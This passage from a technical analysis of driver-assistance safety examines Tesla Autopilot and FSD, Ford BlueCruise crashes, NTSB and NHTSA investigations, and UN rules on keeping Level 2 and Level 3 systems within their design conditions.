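After Williston, the NTSB asked six manufacturers of Level 2 systems (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla) to add safeguards that limit each system to the conditions it was designed for. It also asked them to find better ways of sensing whether the driver is paying attention, and asked NHTSA to develop a method for verifying the safeguards. By January 2020, the NTSB had rated five of the companies' replies acceptable, but Tesla had not formally replied to either request.

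During the investigation of another crash, Tesla wrote that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It considered Autopilot safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take over.

SAE International's standard, which Tesla cited, supports only part of this. Under the standard, a Level 2 system has an ODD, but the driver judges when to switch the system on. Only systems at Level 3 and above are expected to block activation outside their ODD. The standard is a classification, so it doesn't prevent a manufacturer or regulator from asking more of a Level 2 system.

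NHTSA also declined the request made to it. In its first reply, NHTSA (2018) wrote that it had no plans for a verification method and would use its power to act on safety defects if a pattern of them emerged. NHTSA (2020) gave fuller reasons:

- Design conditions have many dimensions, including speed, road type, weather, light and traffic.
- Level 2 systems differ widely, and manufacturers can change them through software updates.
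- American safety standards have to be objective and practicable, and one test for every system and condition would be extremely hard to write.
- A system that works only on mapped roads won't switch on at a test track, so engineers can't safely test its other limits there.
- Drivers of Level 2 cars must remain fully engaged anyway.

The first four are good reasons not to attempt a single test that covers everything, but weaker reasons to do nothing about road type, the condition at issue in both crashes. Tesla's software already classified roads in 2016, and the point about test tracks depends on manufacturers being able to restrict a system to mapped roads. An inspector could check such a restriction by trying to switch the system on at a sample of ordinary junctions, although this would mean testing on public roads.

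Tesla bases its own position on NHTSA's last reason. A Level 2 car always has a driver, and an attentive driver can brake for a crossing truck. If so, using the system outside its conditions is no more dangerous than using ordinary cruise control, which also does not brake for crossing trucks and is not confined to motorways. In the notation of the stop sign example, Tesla relies on d_out being close to 1, meaning that the driver catches nearly every failure outside the scope.

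The NTSB starts from the same facts about the machine but makes different assumptions about people. It argues that engineers know where the system fails, while many drivers don't. People are also poor at watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and a system that steers gives them less to do than cruise control does. A driver is therefore least likely to catch a failure when the system has been working well, so the NTSB concludes that the car should prevent the system from being used in conditions where it is known to fail.

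### How attentive drivers were

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether drivers who use these systems keep watching the road. The NTSB cited decades of research in which people performed badly at passive vigilance tasks. It also pointed out that hands on a wheel are poor evidence of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel while looking elsewhere.

The largest body of evidence from Autopilot itself comes from an NHTSA investigation of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excluded 489 of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal.

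NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies 109 frontal crashes with enough data to measure how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19. In 82% of the 135 crashes where investigators could establish the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied the car's checks on their attention. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway with cross traffic hit the side of a turning truck, much as in the Williston crash seven years earlier.

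These figures show that drivers often fail to catch the system's mistakes, but they don't show how often this happens per mile. A driver who looks up and brakes in time doesn't appear in a set of crashes, so the 82% is not an estimate of how many Autopilot users are inattentive. Tesla's crash statistics are too incomplete to establish the rate per mile. NHTSA found that Tesla learns mainly of crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes reported to American police.

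NHTSA's analysis doesn't compare crash rates with and without Autopilot on the same kinds of road, so it can't show how many lives a road restriction would save. Drivers who can't use Autopilot on a rural highway will still drive there, and they sometimes hit trucks too. The case for the restriction therefore rests on the known gap in the system and the evidence of inattention, rather than on a measured benefit.

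Restricting the system to limited-access highways would also not prevent many crashes. The NTSB investigated two other crashes in California, both on freeways. In Culver City in 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a parked fire truck at 31 mph. Two months later in Mountain View, Autosteer steered a car out of its lane and towards a damaged crash barrier. The car hit the barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. In 145 of NHTSA's 467 crashes, the car left the road in low-traction conditions, such as on wet surfaces. Tesla recommended against using Autopilot in those conditions, but a check of the road type would have allowed it.

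Even so, Tesla's premise looks weak as a general claim about drivers. It would hold for drivers who follow the manual, but the crash data show that a manual and a check for hands on the wheel don't reliably make drivers do so. The Californian crashes are a reason for both better attention monitoring and limits on where the system works, which the NTSB asked for in 2017.

### The defect investigation and the 2023 recall

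NHTSA's view of Autopilot changed over these years. After its first investigation, prompted by the Williston crash, NHTSA found no defect and noted that Autopilot requires the driver's continual and full attention. After reviewing the 956 crashes, it concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a system that did a great deal by itself. It said this created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which led to foreseeable misuse.

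NHTSA compared Tesla's system with other manufacturers' and called Tesla an industry outlier. In the other cars it tested, lane centring paused when the driver adjusted the steering and then resumed by itself. Tesla's Autosteer resisted the driver's adjustment and then switched off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

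On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 vehicles in the United States equipped with any version of Autopilot. In its filing it accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

- an optional setting to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two, so that steering by hand turns off the cruise control along with Autosteer
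- stricter attention checks when a car off the highway approaches traffic controls
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger and more prominent alerts on some models

The second part was Tesla's response to drivers being able to use Autopilot off the highway. They still can, but the car monitors them more closely near traffic controls, such as lights or stop signs. This might not have helped in either Florida crash, because neither highway had a traffic signal at the crash site and the stop sign at Delray Beach faced the truck. The closer monitoring after activation is more relevant to Delray Beach, where the driver had been using Autosteer for less than ten seconds.

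Tesla had responded to the Williston crash in a similar way, with a software update in September 2016 that shortened the time before the first warning and locked drivers out of Autosteer after they ignored three sequences of alerts. Its warning times depended partly on the type of road, but the update did not restrict where Autopilot worked. In October 2021, according to PBS, the head of the NTSB was still urging Tesla to limit the system to suitable roads.

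In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had fixed the defect, and it found several early reasons for doubt. It had identified 20 crashes in cars with the update, nine of them frontal. With the camera inside the car covered, its testers found that the update made no discernible difference to when the warnings began. Owners also had to select the one-pull setting themselves, and could turn it off while driving.

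Twenty crashes alone don't show that the remedy failed, because the crash rate also depends on the distance driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the update, which would allow a comparison of crash rates. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. Its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had received the update by January 2026.

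The wider dispute has continued over other systems and conditions. NHTSA has also investigated how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, and the NTSB issued new recommendations in 2026 after crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise.

### What the UN rules require at the boundary

Many countries outside the United States apply UN vehicle regulations, under which an authority must approve a type of car before its manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. Two of the UN regulations cover automated steering, one at Level 2 and the other at Level 3. They differ in how they divide responsibility for keeping the system within its conditions.

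Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers Level 3 lane keeping, which allows the driver to stop watching the road. The system therefore has to detect whether it is within its conditions. It may be active only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier or similar separation between the two directions of traffic. US 441 at Delray Beach has bicycle lanes on both sides, so a system that met this rule could not have switched on there.

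When a Level 3 system approaches a boundary it can foresee, such as the end of a motorway, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that the car could still stop before the boundary if nobody responded. The car normally has to wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop by itself, and then brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation has allowed since a 2022 amendment, the car covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds and another 160 while braking, so the request has to come at least 520 metres before the motorway ends. For a boundary it can't foresee, such as sudden heavy rain, the system must make the request as soon as it detects the problem.

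UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which the UN calls driver control assistance systems. The driver remains responsible throughout, as Tesla argued. But the manufacturer must declare the system's boundaries, and the system must not switch on if it detects that it is outside them. If it detects this when already on, it must inform the driver and withdraw its assistance in a way the driver can control. It doesn't have to stop the car merely because it has reached a boundary.

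The regulation also requires the system to monitor where drivers are looking and to warn them after they have looked away for no more than about five seconds. If the Delray Beach driver looked away when the car stopped detecting his hands, such a warning would have come nearly three seconds before the impact. That might have been enough time to slow the car, but probably not to stop it.

On the disputed point, Regulation 171 is closer to the NTSB's position than to Tesla's, because it requires the system to observe its own limits even though the driver is responsible. However, the manufacturer sets those limits, and can include roads with junctions if it satisfies the approval authority that the system is safe there. The rule also depends on what the car can detect. A map can show that a road has junctions, but a camera may not detect that fog or glare has become too severe for it to see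 a truck.

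## The 2024 Ford BlueCruise crashes into stationary vehicles

Ford's BlueCruise, a partial automation (Level 2) system, already had the kind of limit that the NTSB wanted Tesla to add to Autopilot. It uses the car's GPS position to restrict hands-free driving to what Ford calls Blue Zones, which are limited-access highways with detailed digital maps. In two crashes eight days apart in early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles, killing three people in total. Both cars were in hands-free mode on Blue Zones.

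The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concluded that the circumstances (darkness, highway speed and a stationary vehicle) were "likely outside the capabilities" of the cars' collision avoidance systems. Ford allowed hands-free driving at night and at up to 80 mph, and a vehicle can break down on any highway.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

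At 9:48 p.m., a Ford Mach-E was travelling on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, 5 mph above the limit. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The Ford hit it without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

The road was straight, dry and lit. The Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, and at least some of its rear lights were probably on. A driver some way ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda and changed lanes in time.

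Nobody knows what the Ford's sensors detected. The module that should have stored this information recorded nothing, possibly because the crash cut off its power. Another module recorded that automatic emergency braking was switched on but that the car never sent a command to activate it.

### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

At 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. According to the police, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra, one standing on the road and the other getting out of his car, both died.

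This time the module worked, and it stored what the combined camera and radar data showed during the last two seconds.

| Time before impact | Vehicle registered ahead |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle about 230 feet away, to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | None |
| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle about 49 feet away |
| 0.2 seconds | A stationary vehicle about 26 feet away |

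The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars, and the stationary one was the Elantra. The system's confidence in the detection was 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The car requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, and the NTSB could not determine whether the driver received it.

At 71 mph, a car covers about 42 feet in 0.4 seconds. Full braking from that distance would have reduced the speed at impact by only about 7 mph.

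The car also stored a picture that its forward camera took one second before impact. Investigators could make out the Elantra about 100 feet away and what looked like a person beside it. They knew what to look for, but the picture suggests that the Elantra was visible to the camera before the car registered it. The camera software reported no threat during the two seconds.

### Why neither car braked

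Two functions could have slowed the cars: adaptive cruise control, which is part of BlueCruise, and automatic emergency braking, which is separate from it.

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling faster than 65 mph. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the threshold as 62 mph. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never detected the vehicle moving. The limit doesn't apply to a car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford, because the sensors have already tracked it in motion. Both Fords were travelling at more than 70 mph, so the cruise control would not have slowed for the Honda or the Elantra even if the sensors had identified them correctly.

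That left emergency braking, which had no such speed limit for vehicles but needed high confidence from the camera and radar together. In Philadelphia, the late detection probably came from the radar alone. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect the current generation of these systems to reach the required confidence for a stationary vehicle when approached at high speed at night.

In the owner's manual, Ford warned that the cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph threshold. Ford said that emergency braking worked up to the car's maximum speed for both moving and stationary vehicles, and warned that detection of vehicles without tail lights was limited at night. The Honda and the Elantra probably both had lights on, so even an owner who remembered the warning would have had little reason to expect the car to miss them.

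### The cost of false braking

Ford set the threshold to reduce the risk of braking for something that isn't there. Radar measures speed well, so a moving vehicle stands out from its surroundings. A stopped car is harder to tell apart from a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment, because the Ford approaches all of them at the same speed. If the Ford mistakes a bridge for a stopped vehicle and brakes at 75 mph, the driver behind may run into it.

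A hypothetical example shows why this is a serious problem. Suppose a car passes ten signs and bridges an hour, and its radar misidentifies one in 1,000 of them as a stopped vehicle. Suppose also that the car encounters a real stopped vehicle in its lane once in 1,000 hours. If it braked whenever the radar reported a stopped vehicle, it would brake needlessly ten times and correctly once over those 1,000 hours.

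Requiring the camera to confirm the radar's detections would greatly reduce needless braking. If the camera confirmed only one in 100 of the radar's mistakes, the car would brake needlessly once in 10,000 hours. But if the camera recognised only half of all stopped vehicles at night, the car would fail to brake for the other half. Runtime monitors for scope compliance involve the same trade-off between false alarms and missed detections.

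The choice is harder at higher speeds because the car has to make it from further away. If the cruise control brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 220 feet to stop from 45 mph, 460 feet from 65 mph and 700 feet from 80 mph. Ford's representatives said that the system is more likely to pick the wrong target at long range, and that Ford's approach to this risk was consistent with the rest of the industry.

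This is a good reason for the cruise control not to brake at 75 mph for an object it can't identify, but it doesn't justify allowing hands-free driving at that speed. Ford could have limited hands-free driving to speeds at which the sensors had enough time to tell a car from a bridge. That would have reduced both kinds of error, but it would have made the product slower and less attractive.

### Permitted speeds and tested speeds

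When Ford built these cars, no federal standard covered emergency braking. NHTSA and IIHS tested the feature against a stopped car at up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three organisations' tests. The table compares the test speeds with the speeds Ford permitted.

| Speed | Hands-free driving | Cruise control slows for a vehicle never seen moving | Who tested emergency braking for a stopped car |
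|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 mph | Permitted | If the sensors identify it | NHTSA, IIHS and Euro NCAP |
| 25 to 50 mph | Permitted | If the sensors identify it | Euro NCAP |
| 50 to 65 mph | Permitted | If the sensors identify it | None of them |
| 65 to 80 mph | Permitted | No | None of them |
| 80 to 113 mph | Hands on the wheel | No | None of them |

Both crashes belong in the fourth row. The good test results did not cover that row, just as a sign reader's score on summer images doesn't cover snow. The NTSB was therefore not surprised that the systems failed to respond.

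Checking the car's position could not have helped, because both cars were on roads on Ford's permitted list, so p_out was zero by that measure. But if the scope is defined as the conditions in which the car can brake for what is in front of it, both cars were outside it.

To keep BlueCruise within its abilities, Ford would have to limit the car's speed, perhaps only at night, so that the system could handle a stopped vehicle whenever one appeared. The car can measure its own speed and the darkness, but the limit can't depend on detecting a stopped vehicle, because the car tends to miss them.

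One could reply, much as Tesla has about Autopilot, that gaps in a Level 2 system are acceptable because an attentive driver handles what the system can't. On that view, the ODD only has to suit the car and driver together. Whether it suited them in these crashes depends on how well the drivers were watching.

### What the drivers were doing

The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Police found no sign that he was intoxicated.

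BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera, which is more direct than Tesla's method of measuring force on the steering wheel. It gave an alert after the driver looked away for five seconds straight, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The NTSB calculated that the driver was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. He received two alerts in that time, at 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the final five seconds, his short glances at the road kept restarting the count, and the car classified him as attentive.

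Euro NCAP's current criteria for a top rating are stricter. A car has to detect when the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. A system like that would probably have warned the San Antonio driver about his repeated glances.

The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Her blood also contained cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment. She was driving 27 mph over the speed limit and was probably using a phone.

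A picture from the driver-facing camera shows the driver holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The car recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the road for all of the last five seconds before the crash. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar Mach-E and had him look at a phone. The car classified him as looking at the road every time, because its camera was on the steering column and a phone held above it was out of view.

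With no other traffic in the way, the Elantra would have been in view for about five seconds at 71 mph and almost eight at 45 mph. The Genesis may have hidden it for part of that time, but the recording is too short to show for how long.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation, and that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's impairment and distraction. In San Antonio, BlueCruise's failure to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the road also contributed. The Honda's driver had about four times the legal limit of alcohol in his blood, which may be why he stopped there. In Philadelphia, the contributing factors were the driver's speed and Ford's failure to build effective speed control into BlueCruise.

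The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence against BlueCruise than the San Antonio crash, because a drunk driver looking at a phone at 72 mph might well have hit the Elantra in any car. The San Antonio driver was looking at a map, which is common, and the system that was supposed to keep his attention on the road accepted glances too short for him to notice a stopped car.

Other evidence also suggests that drivers don't reliably compensate for what these systems miss. Studies cited by the NTSB found that people do more things unrelated to driving when using Level 2 systems than when driving manually. An IIHS comparison of Nissan and BMW models found no lower crash rate in cars with Level 2 systems than in similar cars with only crash avoidance features.

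### The new federal braking standard

In May 2024, two months after the second crash, NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, a standard for automatic emergency braking that most new passenger vehicles must meet from September 2029. As the NTSB described it in March 2026, a car must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph. From 62 to about 90 mph, emergency braking must activate, but the standard doesn't specify how much it must slow the car. The requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights.

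This standard would have required a car obeying the 45 mph limit in Philadelphia to stop before reaching the Elantra. At the speeds the two Fords were travelling, it would have required the car only to start braking before impact.

Even partial braking could save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car needs about 146 feet to stop from 62 mph with hard braking on a dry road. If a car travelling at 74 mph began to brake at the same distance, it would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph. According to a study of American crash data, hitting it at 39 mph instead of 74 mph would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

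The standard doesn't guarantee this result, because a car that starts braking just before a 74 mph impact could also comply. Even under the standard, drivers could use BlueCruise hands-free at up to 80 mph, which is 18 mph above the highest speed at which the standard requires a car to avoid a stopped vehicle.

Tests at higher speeds are possible. Since 2024, Euro NCAP has rated how adaptive cruise control responds to other vehicles, and its October 2025 protocol tests cars approaching a stationary vehicle at up to about 81 mph. A manufacturer could use the results to set the maximum speed of its hands-free mode, though the protocol doesn't show that current cars pass.

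### Tying maximum speed to capability

The NTSB recommended that the US Department of Transportation write guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. It found BlueCruise's 113 mph limit in hands-on mode "clearly excessive", although neither driver was using that mode.

The NTSB asked Ford for two narrower changes to BlueCruise in new cars. One was to make emergency braking compulsory whenever BlueCruise is on. Drivers can currently switch off emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise, though neither driver in the crashes had done so.

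The other change is to Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which reads speed limits from signs and maps and adjusts the car's speed accordingly. Drivers can use BlueCruise without it, and can set it to go up to 20 mph over the limit. The Philadelphia driver was exceeding the limit by more than that, so she can't have had it on. Even if she had, the highest setting would have let her drive at 65 mph in the work zone. The NTSB asked Ford to reduce the 20 mph margin to suit the system's abilities and the complexity of the road.

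A smaller margin would have made a large difference in Philadelphia, where the car would have been travelling at about 45 or 50 mph, but almost none in San Antonio, where the speed limit was 70 mph. A car obeying that limit would still have been above the speed at which the cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles. Only a maximum speed based on what the system can do would have addressed the San Antonio crash.

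If Ford capped BlueCruise at 65 mph, a car using it on a 70 mph highway would be slower than the traffic around it. Drivers in a hurry would switch the system off, though they would then have to steer and might look at the road more. The cap would also have to cover the hands-on mode, because accelerating past 80 mph in hands-free mode switches the car to hands-on mode. At night, the cap would help only if the sensors could recognise a stopped car at 65 mph, which is doubtful given Ford's comments. Test results at several speeds, by day and by night, would be a better basis for the cap than the cruise control's existing threshold.

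Adding the 65 mph threshold to the manual would be easier, and owners should know about it, but doing so probably would not have prevented either crash. The NTSB noted that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor, and it does not consider it effective to expect drivers to weigh such limits themselves.

The guidelines would not be binding. The NTSB (2026) sent letters in April 2026 asking the department, NHTSA and Ford to reply within 90 days. WardsAuto reported that Ford had not answered its request for comment on the findings by publication.

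### NHTSA's investigation of BlueCruise

The NTSB found no mechanical defects in either Ford that predated the crashes, and the cruise control's designers had chosen its threshold deliberately. NHTSA has to decide whether a system that works as intended can still have a safety defect, which would allow the agency to demand a recall.

NHTSA opened an investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, in January 2025. The analysis covers about 129,000 Mach-Es from 2021 to 2024. By then, NHTSA had identified two further crashes in which a Mach-E with BlueCruise hit something stationary or slow in its lane. Many owners of BlueCruise cars and of other Fords with similar cruise control had also complained that the system didn't slow for stopped or slow vehicles, forcing them to brake hard. These are owners' accounts, but they describe the same limitation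 in cases where the driver was paying attention.

In June 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) asked Ford for the engineering reasons behind any speed threshold on braking and the alternatives it had considered. It also asked how BlueCruise behaves in construction zones and low light, and how well owners understand its limits. Ford's answers could show whether it considered a lower maximum speed. CBT News still described the investigation as an engineering analysis after the NTSB's meeting in March 2026, and NHTSA appears not to have closed it since.

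NHTSA also asked how many miles people have driven with the system on, as it did in its review of Tesla's recall. Drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles by autumn 2026, according to Ford figures reported by Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Ford's reports to NHTSA list 35 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal, but the list includes crashes involving its hands-on systems.

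The list of crashes is probably incomplete as well. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. A low crash rate could therefore mean that BlueCruise is safe or that Ford hasn't heard about some crashes.

At least one other driver-assistance system has this problem. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating comma.ai's openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

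## Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a partial automation (Level 2) system like BlueCruise, but it also works on city streets and relies entirely on cameras to see the road. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD warns drivers in time when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view. A runtime monitor is supposed to give that warning, so the investigation concerns Tesla's monitor as well as its perception software. NHTSA's concerns are still allegations, and it has not decided whether the cars have a safety defect.

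NHTSA opened the investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers 3,203,754 cars, up from about 2.4 million, and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

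NHTSA also narrowed the alleged defect. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described a failure to fully detect reduced visibility or respond to it appropriately, so a car that promptly warned its driver but drove on too fast could have been defective. Since March 2026, the alleged defect has been a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. Under this wording, an inability to see through dense fog is not itself a defect if FSD detects the problem and warns the driver in time to take over.

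### From radar and cameras to cameras alone

Until 2021, Tesla's cars combined camera images with measurements from a forward radar. Radar measures the echoes of radio waves it sends out, so it doesn't depend on daylight, and fog and dust affect it much less than they affect a camera. Tesla removed the radar from new cars in May 2021, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Tesla engineers had reportedly warned Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

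NHTSA found that Tesla developed its degradation detection system when it began moving to cameras alone, and installed the system in existing and new cars through a software update.

In messages to Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, Musk defended the change. He argued that cameras had become so good that ordinary radar added more noise than information, so cars were safer without it. He conceded that cameras with a high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Lambert pointed him to some that did, and Musk didn't respond to that.

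The crashes described earlier give Musk's argument some support. Ford's radar couldn't reliably distinguish a stopped car from a bridge, and at Delray Beach the Tesla's camera and radar readings of the truck never matched, so the car didn't brake. But radar is much better at detecting moving vehicles, and a system can use it to check the camera without letting it trigger the brakes. If the radar tracked a moving car ahead that the camera didn't, the system could warn the driver that the camera's view might be poor, and a false warning would do less harm than braking needlessly.

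Without radar, the monitor has to assess the cameras mainly from their own images. This can work because recognising fog is easier than recognising a car through it. Dario and colleagues tried an image check on runway images, and their results suggest that a camera-only monitor can detect dense fog, but perhaps with many needless warnings.

### Late warnings and lost vehicles

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or didn't alert the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The perception software and the monitor therefore failed together, which is a particular risk when both depend on the same images.

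Crash records can't show how often the monitor fails, because drivers who get a timely warning usually avoid the crash. Suppose Teslas with FSD on meet dangerous glare or fog 10,000 times, and every driver who gets a timely warning reacts. If the monitor gives a timely warning 99% of the time, 100 drivers get none. If it does so only half the time, 5,000 get none. In either case, nine of the unwarned drivers might crash, and investigators would then find nine crashes without a timely warning.

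Tesla has updated the degradation detection system since the fatal crash on 28 November 2023. It reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months later, and began developing the update the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

The original monitor had failed in these crashes, so the figure is a rough estimate of the share of its failures that the update would correct. That share is at most a third, because a crash the update would have "affected" might still have happened. Even if the nine crashes were a random sample of such failures, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 70%. NHTSA has extended its concerns to the updated version and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

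A monitor can also detect poor visibility but fail to get the driver's attention. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). A driver looking at the road or a phone is more likely to miss a silent message on a screen, though a milder alert could be justified because drivers learn to ignore alarming messages that are usually needless. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and take over.

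### Crashes that may be missing from the count

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD on. NHTSA believes this may have led Tesla to under-report these crashes for parts of the period.

To find the relevant crashes, Tesla has to know that a crash happened, that FSD was on and that visibility was poor. The Autopilot investigation found that Tesla never learns of many crashes. Poor visibility is also hard to search for, because someone has to label it from the video or the car has to record it. If Tesla searched only for crashes in which the car recorded a degraded view, it would miss those in which the monitor failed to detect the problem, which matter most here. NHTSA has not published which limits Tesla described, so this is only one way that Tesla could have missed crashes.

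NHTSA's change to its definition of relevant crashes would reduce this problem. In 2024, the definition included crashes where the car detected poor visibility or a consumer alleged it. In 2026, NHTSA added crashes where a post-crash assessment identified poor visibility.

The count also depends on how promptly Tesla reports crashes. In 2025, NHTSA opened a separate audit after receiving many Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). The seven-month delay after the fatal crash fits this pattern.

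NHTSA has looked at more incidents than the nine it counts. It asked Tesla for data on 22 reported incidents in December 2025 (subject line of Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025) and about eight in March 2026 (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). Some of these incidents may overlap or be unrelated to visibility, so they can't simply be added to the nine.

### Tesla's claim about direct photon counting

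Tesla gave its fullest public answer on glare in a call with investors in April 2025. An analyst said he understood that glare blinds the cameras, and asked how Tesla would deal with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera", according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*.

A camera sensor measures how much light reaches each pixel. An image signal processor normally turns these measurements into a picture, but Musk said this step washes out the image and adds noise when the camera faces the sun. Tesla's software bypasses the processor and uses the sensor's measurements directly, which Musk called "direct photon count". He said a Tesla could therefore drive almost straight at the sun. He also said it could see in fog as well as people can, and probably slightly better than the average person, but he didn't address dust.

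The explanation is plausible but incomplete. An image processor has to fit a wide range of brightness into a picture, so two bright patches that differ in the sensor's measurements can both come out white. Software that uses the measurements directly can still tell them apart. But it can't recover detail from a pixel that has reached its maximum reading, or remove the random noise that stray light adds.

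Stray light can hide a darker object from a camera, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that during one exposure a pixel receives 1,000 photons (particles of light) from the road, and a neighbouring pixel receives 900 from a darker car. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N typically varies by about √N, or about 32 here, and the difference of 100 is easy to see. If glare scatters another 24,000 photons onto each pixel, the difference is still 100, but the random variation grows to √25,000, or about 158, and hides it.

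Averaging over 25 pixels brings the variation back down to about 32. A nearby car covers far more than 25 pixels and stays visible, while a distant one may disappear. Direct photon counting could therefore improve the view in glare, but glare could still shorten the distance at which the car detects things. Fog and dust have a similar effect because they scatter stray light towards the camera, and they also block some of the light from the car ahead.

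Musk's comparison with people doesn't settle the matter either, because people also see poorly in fog and have to slow down. Software with equally good vision would still need to recognise when it can't see far and drive accordingly.

His claim can be tested, because he said Tesla had made the breakthrough "some time ago" and some of the cars that crashed may already have had it. In July 2026, NHTSA asked which crashed cars had the capability and, for each crash, whether it would have improved the system's response, and requested the underlying tests. If FSD failed in glare in cars with direct photon counting, the claim that glare is no longer a problem would be hard to maintain.

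### Whether glare is a problem of input quality or of scope

Kläs and Vollmer treat difficult light as an input quality problem only if it is within the model's scope and the developers have tested the model in it. Tesla's public statements include glare and fog in FSD's scope. NHTSA lists a post in which Tesla said FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a video post that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. If the scope covers all conditions, weather and light can never take the car outside it.

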